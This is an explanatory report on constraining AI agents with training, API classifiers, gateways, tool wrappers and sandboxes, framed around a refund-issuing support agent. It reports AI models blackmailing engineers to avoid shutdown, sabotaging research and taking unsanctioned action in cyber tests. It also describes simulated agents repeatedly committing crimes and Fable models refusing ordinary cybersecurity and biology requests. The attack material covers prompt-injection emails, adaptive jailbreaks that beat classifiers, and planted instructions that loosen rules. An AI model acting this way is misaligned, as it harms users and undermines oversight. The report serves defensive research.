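Even a 0.1% chance of success per email becomes substantial if an attacker can send enough of them. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *p* at 0.1%, that chance is about 1% after ten attempts, 9.5% after 100 and 63% after 1,000. It passes 50% at the 693rd attempt. At the 2.87% failure rate that OpenAI reported for indirect injection, it would pass 50% at the 24th independent attempt.

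If even one email succeeds, the reply can leak the entire customer list. As long as it works correctly, a database that blocks access to any record outside the current ticket will do so no matter how many emails are sent.

Real attempts are rarely independent, however. Some attacks may work nearly every time and others never, so sending the same failed email 1,000 times may achieve nothing. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, gives a success rate of 0.1% for one attempt and "still near-zero" after 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rate after 100 would have been 9.5%. The notes give a single-attempt rate of about 18% for Claude Opus 4.6, so Mythos Preview was far more resistant.

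The formula can also underestimate an attacker. Someone who studies each failure and rewrites the email may do much better on the fiftieth attempt than on the first. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite a study by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks got past 12 defenses against prompt injection and jailbreaks, succeeding more than 90% of the time against most of them. Most of those defenses were originally reported to let through almost no attacks. The near-zero rates in the Trajectory Labs test come from fixed attacks, so they are weak evidence of how the same models would hold up against someone who keeps adjusting.

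### How far training carries over

Developers cannot train on every situation an agent will meet, so the value of a trained rule depends on whether it holds in unfamiliar ones. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) examines why Claude 4 models, in fictional test scenarios, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to prevent their own shutdown. The paper concludes that the main cause was a gap in safety training, which at the time consisted almost entirely of chats without tools and did not carry over well to an agent that reads email and acts on it.

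Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of it behaving well in scenarios similar to those used to test it. The rate of misbehavior across three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime, fell only from 22% to 15%. The researchers then generated new responses with extra instructions that prompted the model to reason about ethics, and deleted those instructions before training. The rate dropped to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. The model behaved well in all of these datasets, but in the more effective ones it also explained why.

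A very different dataset did as well with 3 million tokens as that one had with 85 million. Its examples show a user asking for advice about an ethical dilemma and the assistant giving a careful answer in line with Claude's constitution. Claude never faces the dilemma itself and has no tools to misuse. The quality of the answers mattered. When the researchers skipped the last step of preparing the data, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely, the misbehavior rate in the tests was 19% instead of about 1%.

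Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AI systems that behave admirably. With a large, well-made set of both, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefit of the constitution training persisted through later reinforcement learning. The researchers believe that such documents change how the model expects an AI to behave, and that the model relies on this expectation in situations its safety training doesn't cover. In one test, Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the AI in the scenario was named Claude than when it had another name, which could matter to companies that give their support agents other names.

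Training on scenarios close to a test also makes the test less informative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after such training, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had received the broader training. Although Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the same tests, Kutasov and colleagues say their methods cannot rule out scenarios in which it would take catastrophic action on its own.

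Other experiments suggest that training can carry over to new settings. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training methods against ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a held-out benchmark, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Public benchmarks already measured these problems, so the agents knew what to aim at. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical later training could adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended values they were trained on first.

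Behavior can also improve a lot without becoming fully reliable. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite replays of an incident in which a Claude model took unsanctioned action during cybersecurity tests at the UK AI Security Institute. The original model began the attack again in 83% of replays, while newer Claude models did so in 0% to 13%, depending on the model.

In December 2026, Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which studies the internal workings of models, gave a more pessimistic assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team wrote that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who had to try many datasets before they found ones whose effects generalized. A company that deploys an agent usually can't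 tell which kind of training produced a particular behavior, so it needs to test the agent on its own tasks.

### Changing what agents want or what they can do

Training, like warnings and penalties, works through a model's dispositions, while a permission check works regardless of them. Hyland-Wood and colleagues compared penalties with hard limits in a simulated town of ten agents, all running on one of xAI's Grok models. The agents had 39 tools for activities such as working, talking and voting, including four for committing crimes: punching, intimidating, stealing and arson.

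Under the strict rule, software outside the model refused every call to a crime tool. Under deterrence, the crime took effect, but a victim or witness could report it, and a proven report reduced the influence that determined the offender's pay. In one comparison with five runs per condition, the agents committed 191 crimes with no enforcement and none under the strict rule. Under deterrence, they committed 267 when proof depended on witnesses and 260 when a signed record proved every valid report.

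Few victims had reported crimes because they had to go to the police station to do so. When the researchers let agents report from anywhere, there were somewhat fewer crimes with the signed record than with witnesses (118 compared with 154). But one agent, Anchor, committed 86% of them and received 54 of the 57 penalties. The median time between a penalty and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. Anchor's instructions told it to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its reasoning it treated a report as more conflict.

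This is only indirect evidence about training, since the researchers penalized agents but did not retrain them. A penalty adds text to an agent's input, while training changes the parameters that determine how it responds to text. The penalties were also weak. By the researchers' rough estimate, intimidation gained an agent 80 points of influence but lost it only about 69 on average, even when proof was certain, because victims reported only a third of crimes. Agents other than Anchor did respond somewhat, committing 11 crimes under the signed record and 28 under witness proof.

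The strict rule was bound to eliminate crime, because the software refused all use of the four tools. The agents kept trying anyway, which is more informative. Across all the studies, the software refused 341 attempts in 18 runs. In a variant that allowed a limited number of each crime, agents in one run used up their quota of intimidation and moved on to punching. A limit on actions therefore has to cover every harmful action, including those that nobody has tried yet.

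How well the strict rule worked also depended on who ran it. In the last study, the agents belonged to three organizations, and one organization hosted the software that checked them all. When that host cheated, its own agents committed 71 crimes, and it upheld all 55 of its false accusations against the other organizations' agents. When each organization checked every action for itself, the same cheating produced no crimes and no false convictions. Two of the researchers designed the system that let each organization do its own checking, and all three researchers designed its rule format, though they registered their plans in advance and published every run.

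Hyland-Wood and colleagues leave harm done through messages to training and monitoring. The strict rule could block a punch, but it let agents insult, mislead or manipulate one another through the ordinary messaging tool, because its decision depended on which tool an agent called, not on what the message meant to its recipient.

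## What can a gateway or API enforce?

A check that reads the content of the traffic, not only tool names, has a better chance of catching an agent that misleads a customer. That content is readable at two chokepoints. At the provider API, the model's host can screen every exchange between its customers and the model. At the company's own gateway, the company can screen its agents' calls to models and tools.

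The host mostly looks for misuse that would be dangerous from any customer, such as help building weapons. The company wants its agents to follow its own rules, such as the $200 refund limit.

### Classifiers at the provider API

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to give answers it was trained to refuse. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a defense that Anthropic built outside the model. It targets universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a field. Making a chemical weapon takes many steps, and someone without expertise needs reliable help with nearly all of them. If an attacker has an independent 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a ten-step process, the chance of getting all ten is about 0.6%.

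Developers build the classifiers in three stages:

- They write a constitution, which here is a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, for example, and purifying restricted chemicals is forbidden.
- A model without safety training writes requests and answers in every category. Other steps translate and paraphrase these examples, or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks.
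- The developers train classifiers on the results, along with a collection of ordinary harmless requests that reduces false stops.

The 2025 system had an input classifier that checked the request and an output classifier that checked the answer. After each token the model generated, the output classifier estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful. If the estimate passed a threshold, the host cut the answer off. The check ran during generation because the host can't take back text that a user has already read.

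Anthropic first tested a prototype with 183 active testers, who spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions for a reward of up to $15,000. Nobody found a jailbreak that answered all ten in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for Anthropic to deploy it. One report looked like a complete success, but the researchers found that the classifier had correctly flagged the answer and a software error had delayed the block, letting up to 128 more tokens through.

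A later version of the classifiers was practical to run. Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports a test in which 86% of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts succeeded against the model alone and 4.4% succeeded with the classifiers. The classifiers increased computation by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in the sample of 5,000 conversations.

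Anthropic then invited the public to attack a system guarded this way for a week. The system held for the first five days, but in the last two, four participants got detailed answers to all eight questions. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak. Participants could check their progress with an automatic grader, which a real attacker would lack, but a real attacker could also spend more than a week trying.

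Sharma and colleagues also measured each layer's contribution on a sample of the prompts from the prototype test. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them, and the normally trained model to about 14%. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and using both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%, so the classifiers stopped most of the attacks that got past the model's training. Training looks weak here partly because the testers wrote their prompts to defeat it, and partly because the model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is much older than the models that did well against prompt injection in 2026.

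### Reading the question and the answer together

The 2025 system checked requests and answers separately, and further testing found attacks in which neither looked harmful by itself. An answer is often unclear without its question. If the support agent writes "Yes, that's the right address", it may be confirming where to send a replacement lamp or telling a stranger where another customer lives.

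*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer alongside the request. It checks the request first, then keeps checking as the model writes its answer. An attacker now has to find a disguise that works even when the classifier reads both.

Running a larger classifier on all the traffic took 50% more compute than the older design, so the researchers added a small classifier to screen everything first. It passed suspicious exchanges, about 10% of the total, to a better classifier. Many false alarms were acceptable at the first stage because each one led only to a second check. The final version replaced the small classifier with a method that used far less compute.

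### A probe on the model's activations

When a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads those numbers instead of the text. Cunningham and colleagues used a linear probe, which multiplies every activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

*z* = *w* · *a* + *b*

Here *a* is the list of activations from all the layers, *w* is the list of weights, and *b* is a constant. The probability of harm is 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>), the same formula that preference training applies to the difference between two scores.

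The probe adds little computation because it uses activations the model has to compute anyway. For Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, the researchers estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations, or 21,000 times as many.

The probe is harder to train than to run, because each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to judge an answer while it is still incomplete. If two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to something dangerous, ordinary training would push the probe toward 50% on the shared paragraph. The researchers instead weighted each token by e<sup>*z*/τ</sup>, where *z* is the probe's score for that token and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the weights differ. Tokens that the probe scores as harmless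 then count for little, and a confident false alarm counts for a lot. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens during training, so that one odd score would not stop a harmless answer.

On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-team tests, attacks succeeded against the probe about 1.4% of the time, nearly as low a rate as for a separate classifier trained from Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe raised more false alarms than the classifier on harmless science questions. Combining the two worked best because their scores were less correlated than those of two ordinary classifiers, so each could correct some of the other's mistakes.

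In the final system, the probe scores every exchange. If its score passes a threshold, the separate classifier reads the exchange too, and the system combines their scores:

*z*<sub>final</sub> = 0.55 *z*<sub>probe</sub> + 0.45 *z*<sub>classifier</sub>

If the probe gives a score of 2 and the classifier gives −3, the combined score is −0.25. This lowers the estimated probability of harm from 88% to 44%, so a low classifier score can cancel an alarm from the probe.

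### How well the 2026 system worked

Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month without acting on its verdicts. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the system as a whole would have refused 0.05% of queries. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

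Testers also attacked each version. The table shows the number of high-risk vulnerabilities, which are attacks that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| System | Compute (older design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
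| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is the clearest result. The evidence on robustness is weaker because the testers found so few vulnerabilities. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have revealed about 3.7, and if the attempts were independent, chance would produce one or none about 12% of the time. The tests also used different questions, rewards and guarded models. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in 1,700 hours of testing, but experts outside the bounty program did find some for the version with two ordinary classifiers, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

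Anthropic compares the new design's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% of 2025, but the design accounts for only part of that drop. The 2026 study's version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so most of the improvement probably came from changes to training and thresholds.

### Inside the model or at the API?

The probe is partly a check inside the model and partly a check at the API. It reads the model's internal states, which no downstream gateway receives, so part of the decision point is inside the model. But it doesn't change the model's parameters, and the host runs it and decides what happens when it raises an alarm, so the enforcement point is at the API.

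For most practical purposes, the probe is a check at the API. The host can change its threshold without retraining the model, or use different thresholds for different customers. A company that calls the model over the internet can't add a probe of its own, because the API doesn't send activations. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without a probe. Unlike a text classifier, though, a probe is fitted to the activations of one model, so the host has to train a new probe for each new model.

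### What current models use

Anthropic uses the same design for its most capable models. Its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a probe that screens all traffic and escalates anything related to cybersecurity to a separate classifier, which decides together with the probe. Anthropic weighted the training data toward long agent tasks because those make large-scale abuse possible. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI had a two-stage filter by 2025, but its first stage looked for sensitive topics such as biology, not for jailbreaks.

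When a request to Fable is blocked, a less capable model usually answers it instead. Claude Opus 4.8 answers blocked cybersecurity requests, and Opus 5 answers blocked biology requests (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Blocking a request by mistake therefore harms the user less, so the host can block more.

Anthropic has used that freedom, and many users have complained. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* quotes an IBM security researcher who said in June that Fable 5 rejected anything even tangentially related to cybersecurity, including a request to read a blog post. Fable 5 also launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution to spell out harmless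 uses, generating new training data and retraining the classifier. In testing, the update cut the number of biology requests sent to a less capable model by about 85%. Pogorelec reports that Fable 5.2 then blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early tests, and that Anthropic considers the newer model's safeguards just as strong.

The same speed helps after an attack. Fable 5 returned to service in July with a new classifier, after a jailbreak had led the US government to impose export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the classifier blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases. A fix for a known technique may not stop the next one, though. Before the June launch, the UK AI Security Institute took a few hours to find a jailbreak for single questions about software flaws and about two days to extend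 it to several steps, but it did not get the model to complete a long attack. The institute warned against using those times to compare Fable's safeguards with those of other models, because it had to adapt its methods and had little time.

Even a classifier that understood text perfectly would have trouble with some requests. A security firm hired to break into a client's network may send the same prompts as a criminal. Anthropic says the two differ in who is doing the work and under what authorization, neither of which a classifier can verify from the conversation. As a rough substitute, Fable 5.1 helps users find flaws in source code, which defenders usually have, but blocks the same work on compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to be studying. For riskier work, Anthropic checks an organization's identity before giving it access to Mythos.

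None of this limits the support agent's refunds. The host's classifiers don't enforce the company's $200 limit, and a polite email about a second $175 refund looks nothing like an attack, so the company has to enforce the limit itself.

### A refund request at the company's gateway

Several large vendors now sell gateways for agents. Their products differ in detail, but a gateway handles a request such as the $60 lamp refund in roughly four steps.

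A gateway first authenticates the agent by checking a credential that proves which agent is calling. On Google's platform, an agent receives its identity when a company deploys it. Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* explains that the company can't add this identity later, so it has to redeploy any agent that lacks one. Databricks' *AI governance guide* describes coding agents that act on behalf of a signed-in employee, so what an agent can access depends on that employee's permissions. The support agent answers strangers and doesn't act for an employee, so it needs its own identity and permissions.

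Next, the gateway parses the call into fields that a rule can use: the tool (`issue_refund`), the amount (6,000 cents), and an order number. Where it finds the call depends on its position. Google's policy engine examines the agent's traffic with the model, where a proposed tool call first appears. A gateway in front of the tools receives the call later, once the harness sends it. Okta, a digital identity company, wants to cover both positions. In *Agent gateway lets Okta police AI agent runtime actions* (Anthony, 2026), Okta's product president, Ric Smith, says a full view requires both the conversation going into the model and the actions coming out.

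The gateway then evaluates the policy. In Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon, the company could write its refund limit like this:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"support",
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource == Service::"payments"
)
when {
  context.amount_cents > 0 &&
  context.amount_cents <= 20000
};
```

The principal is the agent making the request, and the context holds the fields the gateway parsed. The rule permits the support agent to issue refunds through the payments service if the amount is above zero and no more than $200. Without the lower limit, a refund of minus $500 would pass, and some payment systems might treat that as a charge.

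Cedar denies any request that no rule permits, so this policy also stops the agent from downloading the customer list. If the amount is missing, the rule produces an error and Cedar skips it, so nothing permits the refund. Cedar also has `forbid` rules, which override permissions, but it skips those too if they produce an error. A limit is therefore safer as a condition on a permission than as a prohibition, because an error then stops the refund instead of letting it through.

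The rule as written would allow both $175 refunds for the chair, because Cedar evaluates each request using only the information sent with it. The gateway would have to keep a running total of refunds for each order and add it to the context. The last condition could then become `context.refunded_cents + context.amount_cents <= 20000`, which would stop the second refund.

Finally, the gateway acts on the result. Cedar returns only allow or deny, while Databricks service policies, which are still in beta, can also require a person's approval. A company using Cedar can do the same by adding a rule that permits larger refunds when an approval field is present. The gateway has to set that field after a person agrees. If the agent could set it, an attacker could use a planted email to get the agent to approve its own refund.

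### Rules in plain English

Some rules are hard to express as conditions on fields. The company might want the agent to give a refund only if the customer has described a fault, and no field contains that information. In Google's system, administrators write such rules in ordinary English, up to 5,000 characters each, and apply them to one tool or to everything an agent does. One of Google's examples tells a shipping agent to use UPS within the United States and DHL within the European Union.

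A language model compares each proposed call with the rules and returns a verdict and a reason. In Google's sample log entry, the engine used 1,859 tokens to allow a refund, on the grounds that it matched the user's request and the order number had the right length. The Cedar rule needs only two comparisons and gives the same answer every time. The English rule can cover more, but its accuracy depends on a model's judgment. It also adds delay, partly because the engine cannot read an answer streamed word by word.

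By default, the engine also checks whether each call matches what the user asked for, and can block a call that breaks no written rule. This check would help if an order record contained planted instructions to send out the customer list, since the customer had asked only about a lamp. It could fail if the attacker wrote the email, since the harness may pass the whole email to the model as the user's request.

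A blocked call can reveal information too. Google lets administrators show users a custom message instead of the engine's reason. The support agent's company should probably do this, because a detailed explanation would help an attacker reword the next email.

### One policy and one log

Suppose the company lowers its refund limit from $200 to $150. An administrator changes one number in the gateway, and the new limit applies to every agent whose refunds go through it. Nobody has to retrain a model, and the limit stays in place when the company switches to a different one. Databricks applies the same controls to models from several providers and to outside coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex. Google Cloud lets a company use one gateway and one policy engine for agents in many projects, as long as they are in the same region.

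A mistake in a shared policy also spreads quickly. If the administrator sets the refund limit to 1,500 cents instead of 15,000, every refund above $15 stops. For this reason, Google's engine has a trial mode that records decisions but blocks nothing. A company can test a new rule on a week of real requests and read the ones the rule would have refused before turning it on.

A single log makes incidents easier to investigate. Databricks can record who called which model or tool and when, along with the full text of requests and responses. An investigator could find every refund the agent issued after a certain email without collecting records from five systems. But the log then holds customers' emails and order details, so the company has to protect it as carefully as the order database. Hosts face a similar trade-off. SC Media reports that Anthropic began keeping business customers' data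 from its most capable models for 30 days as a safety measure, which some regulated companies may not be able to accept.

All these benefits depend on traffic going through the gateway, and agents often have other routes. A gateway is also an attractive target because it concentrates traffic and credentials, as the compromise of LiteLLM, a widely used gateway, showed.

### What the traffic leaves out

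Even when every call crosses the gateway, the traffic lacks some important facts, such as intent. A refund request for a broken lamp reads the same whether or not the customer is honest. Okta plans to add authorization based on an agent's intent to its gateway in 2027. Smith calls this a hard problem, and it is still unclear how narrowly an agent's permissions can be set without blocking legitimate work. An agent with good intentions may also be helping a customer who is lying.

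A gateway also cannot reliably trace the data behind a tool call to its source. If it carries both model and tool traffic, it may hold the customer's email, the order record and the tool call that followed. It can search these for matching text, such as an address that appears in both the email and the call, but it has no direct evidence of which passage led the model to make the call. The model may have paraphrased a passage or combined several. If another program fetched the text and stored it in a database a week earlier, the gateway may have no record of where the text came from.

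The gateway also can't observe what a tool does with a call. The Cedar rule assumes that the payments service counts in cents. If the payments team changes the service to use dollars and nobody updates the rule, a call with an amount of 20,000 will still pass the check, and the customer will receive $20,000 instead of $200. Tools can also have side effects. A call that adds a note to a ticket looks harmless at the gateway, but the ticketing system might email every new note to the customer, including anything confidential the agent wrote in it.

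## What can be enforced at the tools?

The $20,000 refund would be less likely if the payments service enforced the limit itself, because the programmers who switched the service from cents to dollars would see the limit in the same code. The company can also add checks between the model's call and the service, in a wrapper around the tool or a sandbox around the agent.

### Wrappers, sandboxes and the service itself

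A wrapper is a short piece of code that runs just before a tool does. A wrapper on the refund tool can return an error if the amount is over $200. Wrappers can also supply arguments that the model would otherwise choose. If the order-lookup tool has no field for a customer number and the wrapper fills it in from the ticket, a planted email can't make the model request someone else's records through that tool. But an agent that can run its own scripts may be able to contact the order database without calling the tool.

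A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and networks a process can reach. It can't stop an oversized refund, because a $300 refund uses the same connection to the payments service as a $60 one. It helps more with the customer list, because the company can keep exported copies out of the agent's files and block connections to unknown websites. The agent could still send the list through the mail service, which the sandbox has to allow. In *KAIROS*, Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) make the same point about sandboxes in general: isolation determines where a company can stop an agent's effects, but not which ones it should stop.

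The payments service can compare a refund with the price of the lamp, and its limit applies to every program that calls it, including a script the agent wrote. The order database can likewise refuse to return records that don't belong to the customer on the ticket. But a company that rents its mail or payment service from another firm can enforce only the rules that firm offers.

### Credentials that match the ticket

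The easiest way to connect the support agent is to give it one service account, a login that can read and refund every order. The agent then uses the same broad authority for anyone who writes in, which makes it a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler.

The alternative is a separate token for each ticket, issued before the model reads the email. The token identifies the customer, and it can also identify the agent and the ticket, list the permitted actions, and expire after perhaps 15 minutes. The harness or gateway attaches it to each call. The model never receives it, so planted text can't get the model to reveal it.

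The token's short lifetime limits how long a thief could use it and how long the agent keeps a permission after the company withdraws it. The token stays the same after each refund, so the payments service has to keep a running total to enforce a spending limit.

The agent must not be able to choose which customer it requests a token for, or a planted email could get it to request one for another customer. The ticketing system also has to identify customers correctly. If it relies on the sender's address and an attacker forges a customer's address, the attacker's ticket will come with a token for that customer's orders.

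FORGE, the monitor that records what may have influenced each action, can itself add a credential to a web request. Palumbo and colleagues also tested permissions tied to a user and a session, on a team of agents that searches US drug labels for links between drugs and health problems. An agent could query the labels only for a user with the right role, and only after a supervising agent had approved that session. Agents running GPT-4.1 made 40 unapproved queries in 15 trials without enforcement and none with it, and the final answers were correct in all 15 trials either way. Blocked agents asked for approval and tried again, so the average trial took 67 seconds instead of 59. The rule guarantees that the supervising agent approved the session first, but not that it considered the request carefully.

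### Rules about tools and arguments

A token usually grants the same permissions for every ticket of a given kind. *Progent* (2025) describes a wrapper whose rules can be narrower, because a language model writes some of them for each request. The developer wraps the tools and adds general rules, such as the $200 limit. When a request arrives, the model adds rules for that task, perhaps allowing a refund only on the lamp order. Ordinary code checks every tool call against the rules. After a tool returns a result, the model updates the rules if necessary, since the order number may first appear in that result.

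When the model updates the rules, text planted in a tool result may lead it to loosen them, according to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026). Progent can leave any loosening to the user. But the support agent's request is itself a stranger's email, so the model may be working from an attacker's text even when it first writes the rules.

Researchers have tested Progent mainly on AgentDojo, which plants instructions in simulated banking, Slack, travel and office tools. In the reported results, attack success fell from 39.9% to 0% with handwritten rules and to 1.0% with model-written ones. With the model-written rules, the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 79.4% to 76.3%.

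Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, got weaker results when they reran the model-written version on the banking tasks with Gemma 4 26B, an open Google model. Attack success fell from 46.5% to 5.6%, but completion of harmless tasks also fell, from 79.2% to 62.5%. They have a competing design, but they also explain the failures. Twelve of the 16 successful attacks involved two requests to pay a bill that didn't name the payee's account. Rules based on such a request can't specify which account is correct, so the attacker's account number passed.

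### Separating the plan from the data

CaMeL keeps outside text away from the model that decides what to do. This planner model reads only the trusted request and writes a short program. When the program needs information from an email or web page, a second, quarantined model extracts it. The software that runs the program tracks where each value came from and checks those origins before it calls a tool.

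Suppose a manager asks the agent to refund the order in Kim's latest ticket. The program reads the ticket, extracts the order number, looks up the order and issues the refund. Because the program was written before the ticket was read, text planted in the ticket can't add a step that emails the customer list. But the text can supply a false order number, so a rule still has to require that the order belongs to Kim.

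The support agent usually has no request from a manager on which to base a plan. The company could write a fixed program for each common type of ticket, but the agent could then handle only those types.

Hempel and colleagues tested CaMeL with three agent models, and at most 0.4% of attacks succeeded. But with GPT-4.1, the agent completed fewer than half as many harmless tasks as it did without a defense. CaMeL's developers had reported smaller losses of 3 to 32 percentage points, depending on the model. Hempel and colleagues ran every defense without a person to approve blocked actions, which may explain part of the difference. They left CaMeL out of a second benchmark, AgentDyn, because its tasks require the agent to change its plan as it learns more.

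### Permission that depends on history

FORGE leaves planning to the agent but checks each action against the company's rules before it runs. It builds a graph of messages, tool calls and results, with an arrow from each item to whatever it may have influenced. To check an action, FORGE follows the arrows backward to find everything that may have influenced it, then applies the rules to that history and to facts about the action and the authenticated user. If any rule prohibits the action, FORGE blocks it, even if another rule permits it, and gives the agent an explanation so that it can try something else.

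Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on τ²-bench, which simulates airline and retail customer service under long written policies. The models had the policies in their instructions whether or not FORGE enforced them. With enforcement, the average success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. On airline tasks, GPT-5.2 gained 14.5 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.5 gained 7.5, while Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 1.5. Enforcement can improve success because an agent that tries to cancel a ticket against the policy gets an error in time to correct itself.

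The rules for these tests came from translating the policies into Datalog, a logic language. FORGE can use a language model for that step, but a translation may omit a condition or add one that isn't in the policy.

### Turning a written policy into a gate

NOMOS is designed to find such translation errors before they affect a customer. Ordinary code splits the policy into clauses, and a language model proposes rules for them in five separate runs. A checker compares each proposal with the available tools and their arguments, then repairs or rejects rules that could never work. A majority vote across the runs removes unstable proposals. The finished gate doesn't call a model, and it relies on tool results and the user's messages, never on the agent's claims.

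One retail policy told agents to authenticate each customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that do the authenticating. Such mistakes were common. When Yu and colleagues turned off the checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not function.

A rule can also work but enforce the wrong requirement. One clause required agents to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment, but the model turned it into a ban on requesting payment while a bill is overdue. The researchers caught the error by replaying old conversations, where the rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests in successful cases.

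On τ²-bench with Gemma 4 26B, the gate cut the share of the agent's changes to records that violated policy from 66.3% to 2.6% in airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% in retail. The airline agent also made far fewer changes, 116 instead of 353. Its success rate was still higher with the gate, 47.6% compared with 39.2%, though chance could explain the difference. Retail success hardly changed. With Llama 3.3 70B, a weaker agent on these tasks, the gate raised airline success from 22.8% to 46.8%.

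*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) adds a mathematical proof. A language model writes a policy as a Python function, along with one set of conditions that must hold before it runs and another that must hold after. After automatic tests, a program verifier tries to prove that whenever the first set holds, the second will hold once the function has run. If the proof fails, the model uses the error to revise the code.

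On Agent Security Bench, VeriGuard stopped every attack on agents running Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. A language model that judged the agents' actions directly also stopped every attack, but agents completed more of their tasks with VeriGuard (between 57% and 85%) than with the language model as guard (between 40% and 68%).

How the system responded to a violation made a large difference. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, ending the whole task stopped every attack but left no tasks completed. Telling the agent which rule it had broken, without blocking anything, let 11.9% of attacks succeed. Combining the explanation with a block on the offending tool call stopped all the attacks, and the agent completed 63.3% of its tasks.

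VeriGuard's proof covers the function but not the information it receives. A language model reads the agent's activity and fills in the function's arguments. If the model misreads a $2,000 refund as $200, the function will check $200 against its limit and could allow a refund that exceeds it.

### Running a command before allowing it

A call to `issue_refund` has a fairly clear meaning, but a coding agent's command to run a Python script could do almost anything. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) runs the command in a disposable sandbox to find out what it does. File changes go to a temporary layer, and a proxy holds outgoing network requests. Tether traces the command's requests to the operating system and summarizes them as actions such as "copy" or "upload". If the policy allows those actions, Tether makes the changes permanent. Otherwise, it discards them.

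Tether also attaches labels to data and carries them from file to file. Suppose an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory over it, and runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second, because the report file now has the inventory's label. A check on the command's text alone would allow both uploads or block both.

In tests on two coding-agent benchmarks, Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope but also stopped 4.7% of harmless runs. Its scope excludes background processes and databases because it can't yet follow their activity in detail. The researchers refined their policy by running drafts on benchmark traces, so the policy may do worse on new tasks. This method can't stop some attacks, such as malicious code written into a file the agent may edit. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of runs on one benchmark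 and 22.1% on the other require a judgment about content that can't be written as a formal rule.

### Holding an effect until it would become irreversible

Tether decides after each command, but the evidence of harm may appear several steps later. Kairos, the design by Hempel and colleagues, can wait longer. It runs the agent in a small virtual machine and controls the machine's connections to outside files and networks. Each proposed effect leads to one of three decisions:

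- Kairos refuses the effect if a rule forbids it.
- It releases the effect if the values that steer it, such as a recipient or a command, come from a trusted source and the destination may receive the data.
- Otherwise, it holds the effect while the agent continues. A language model or a person later decides whether to release it.

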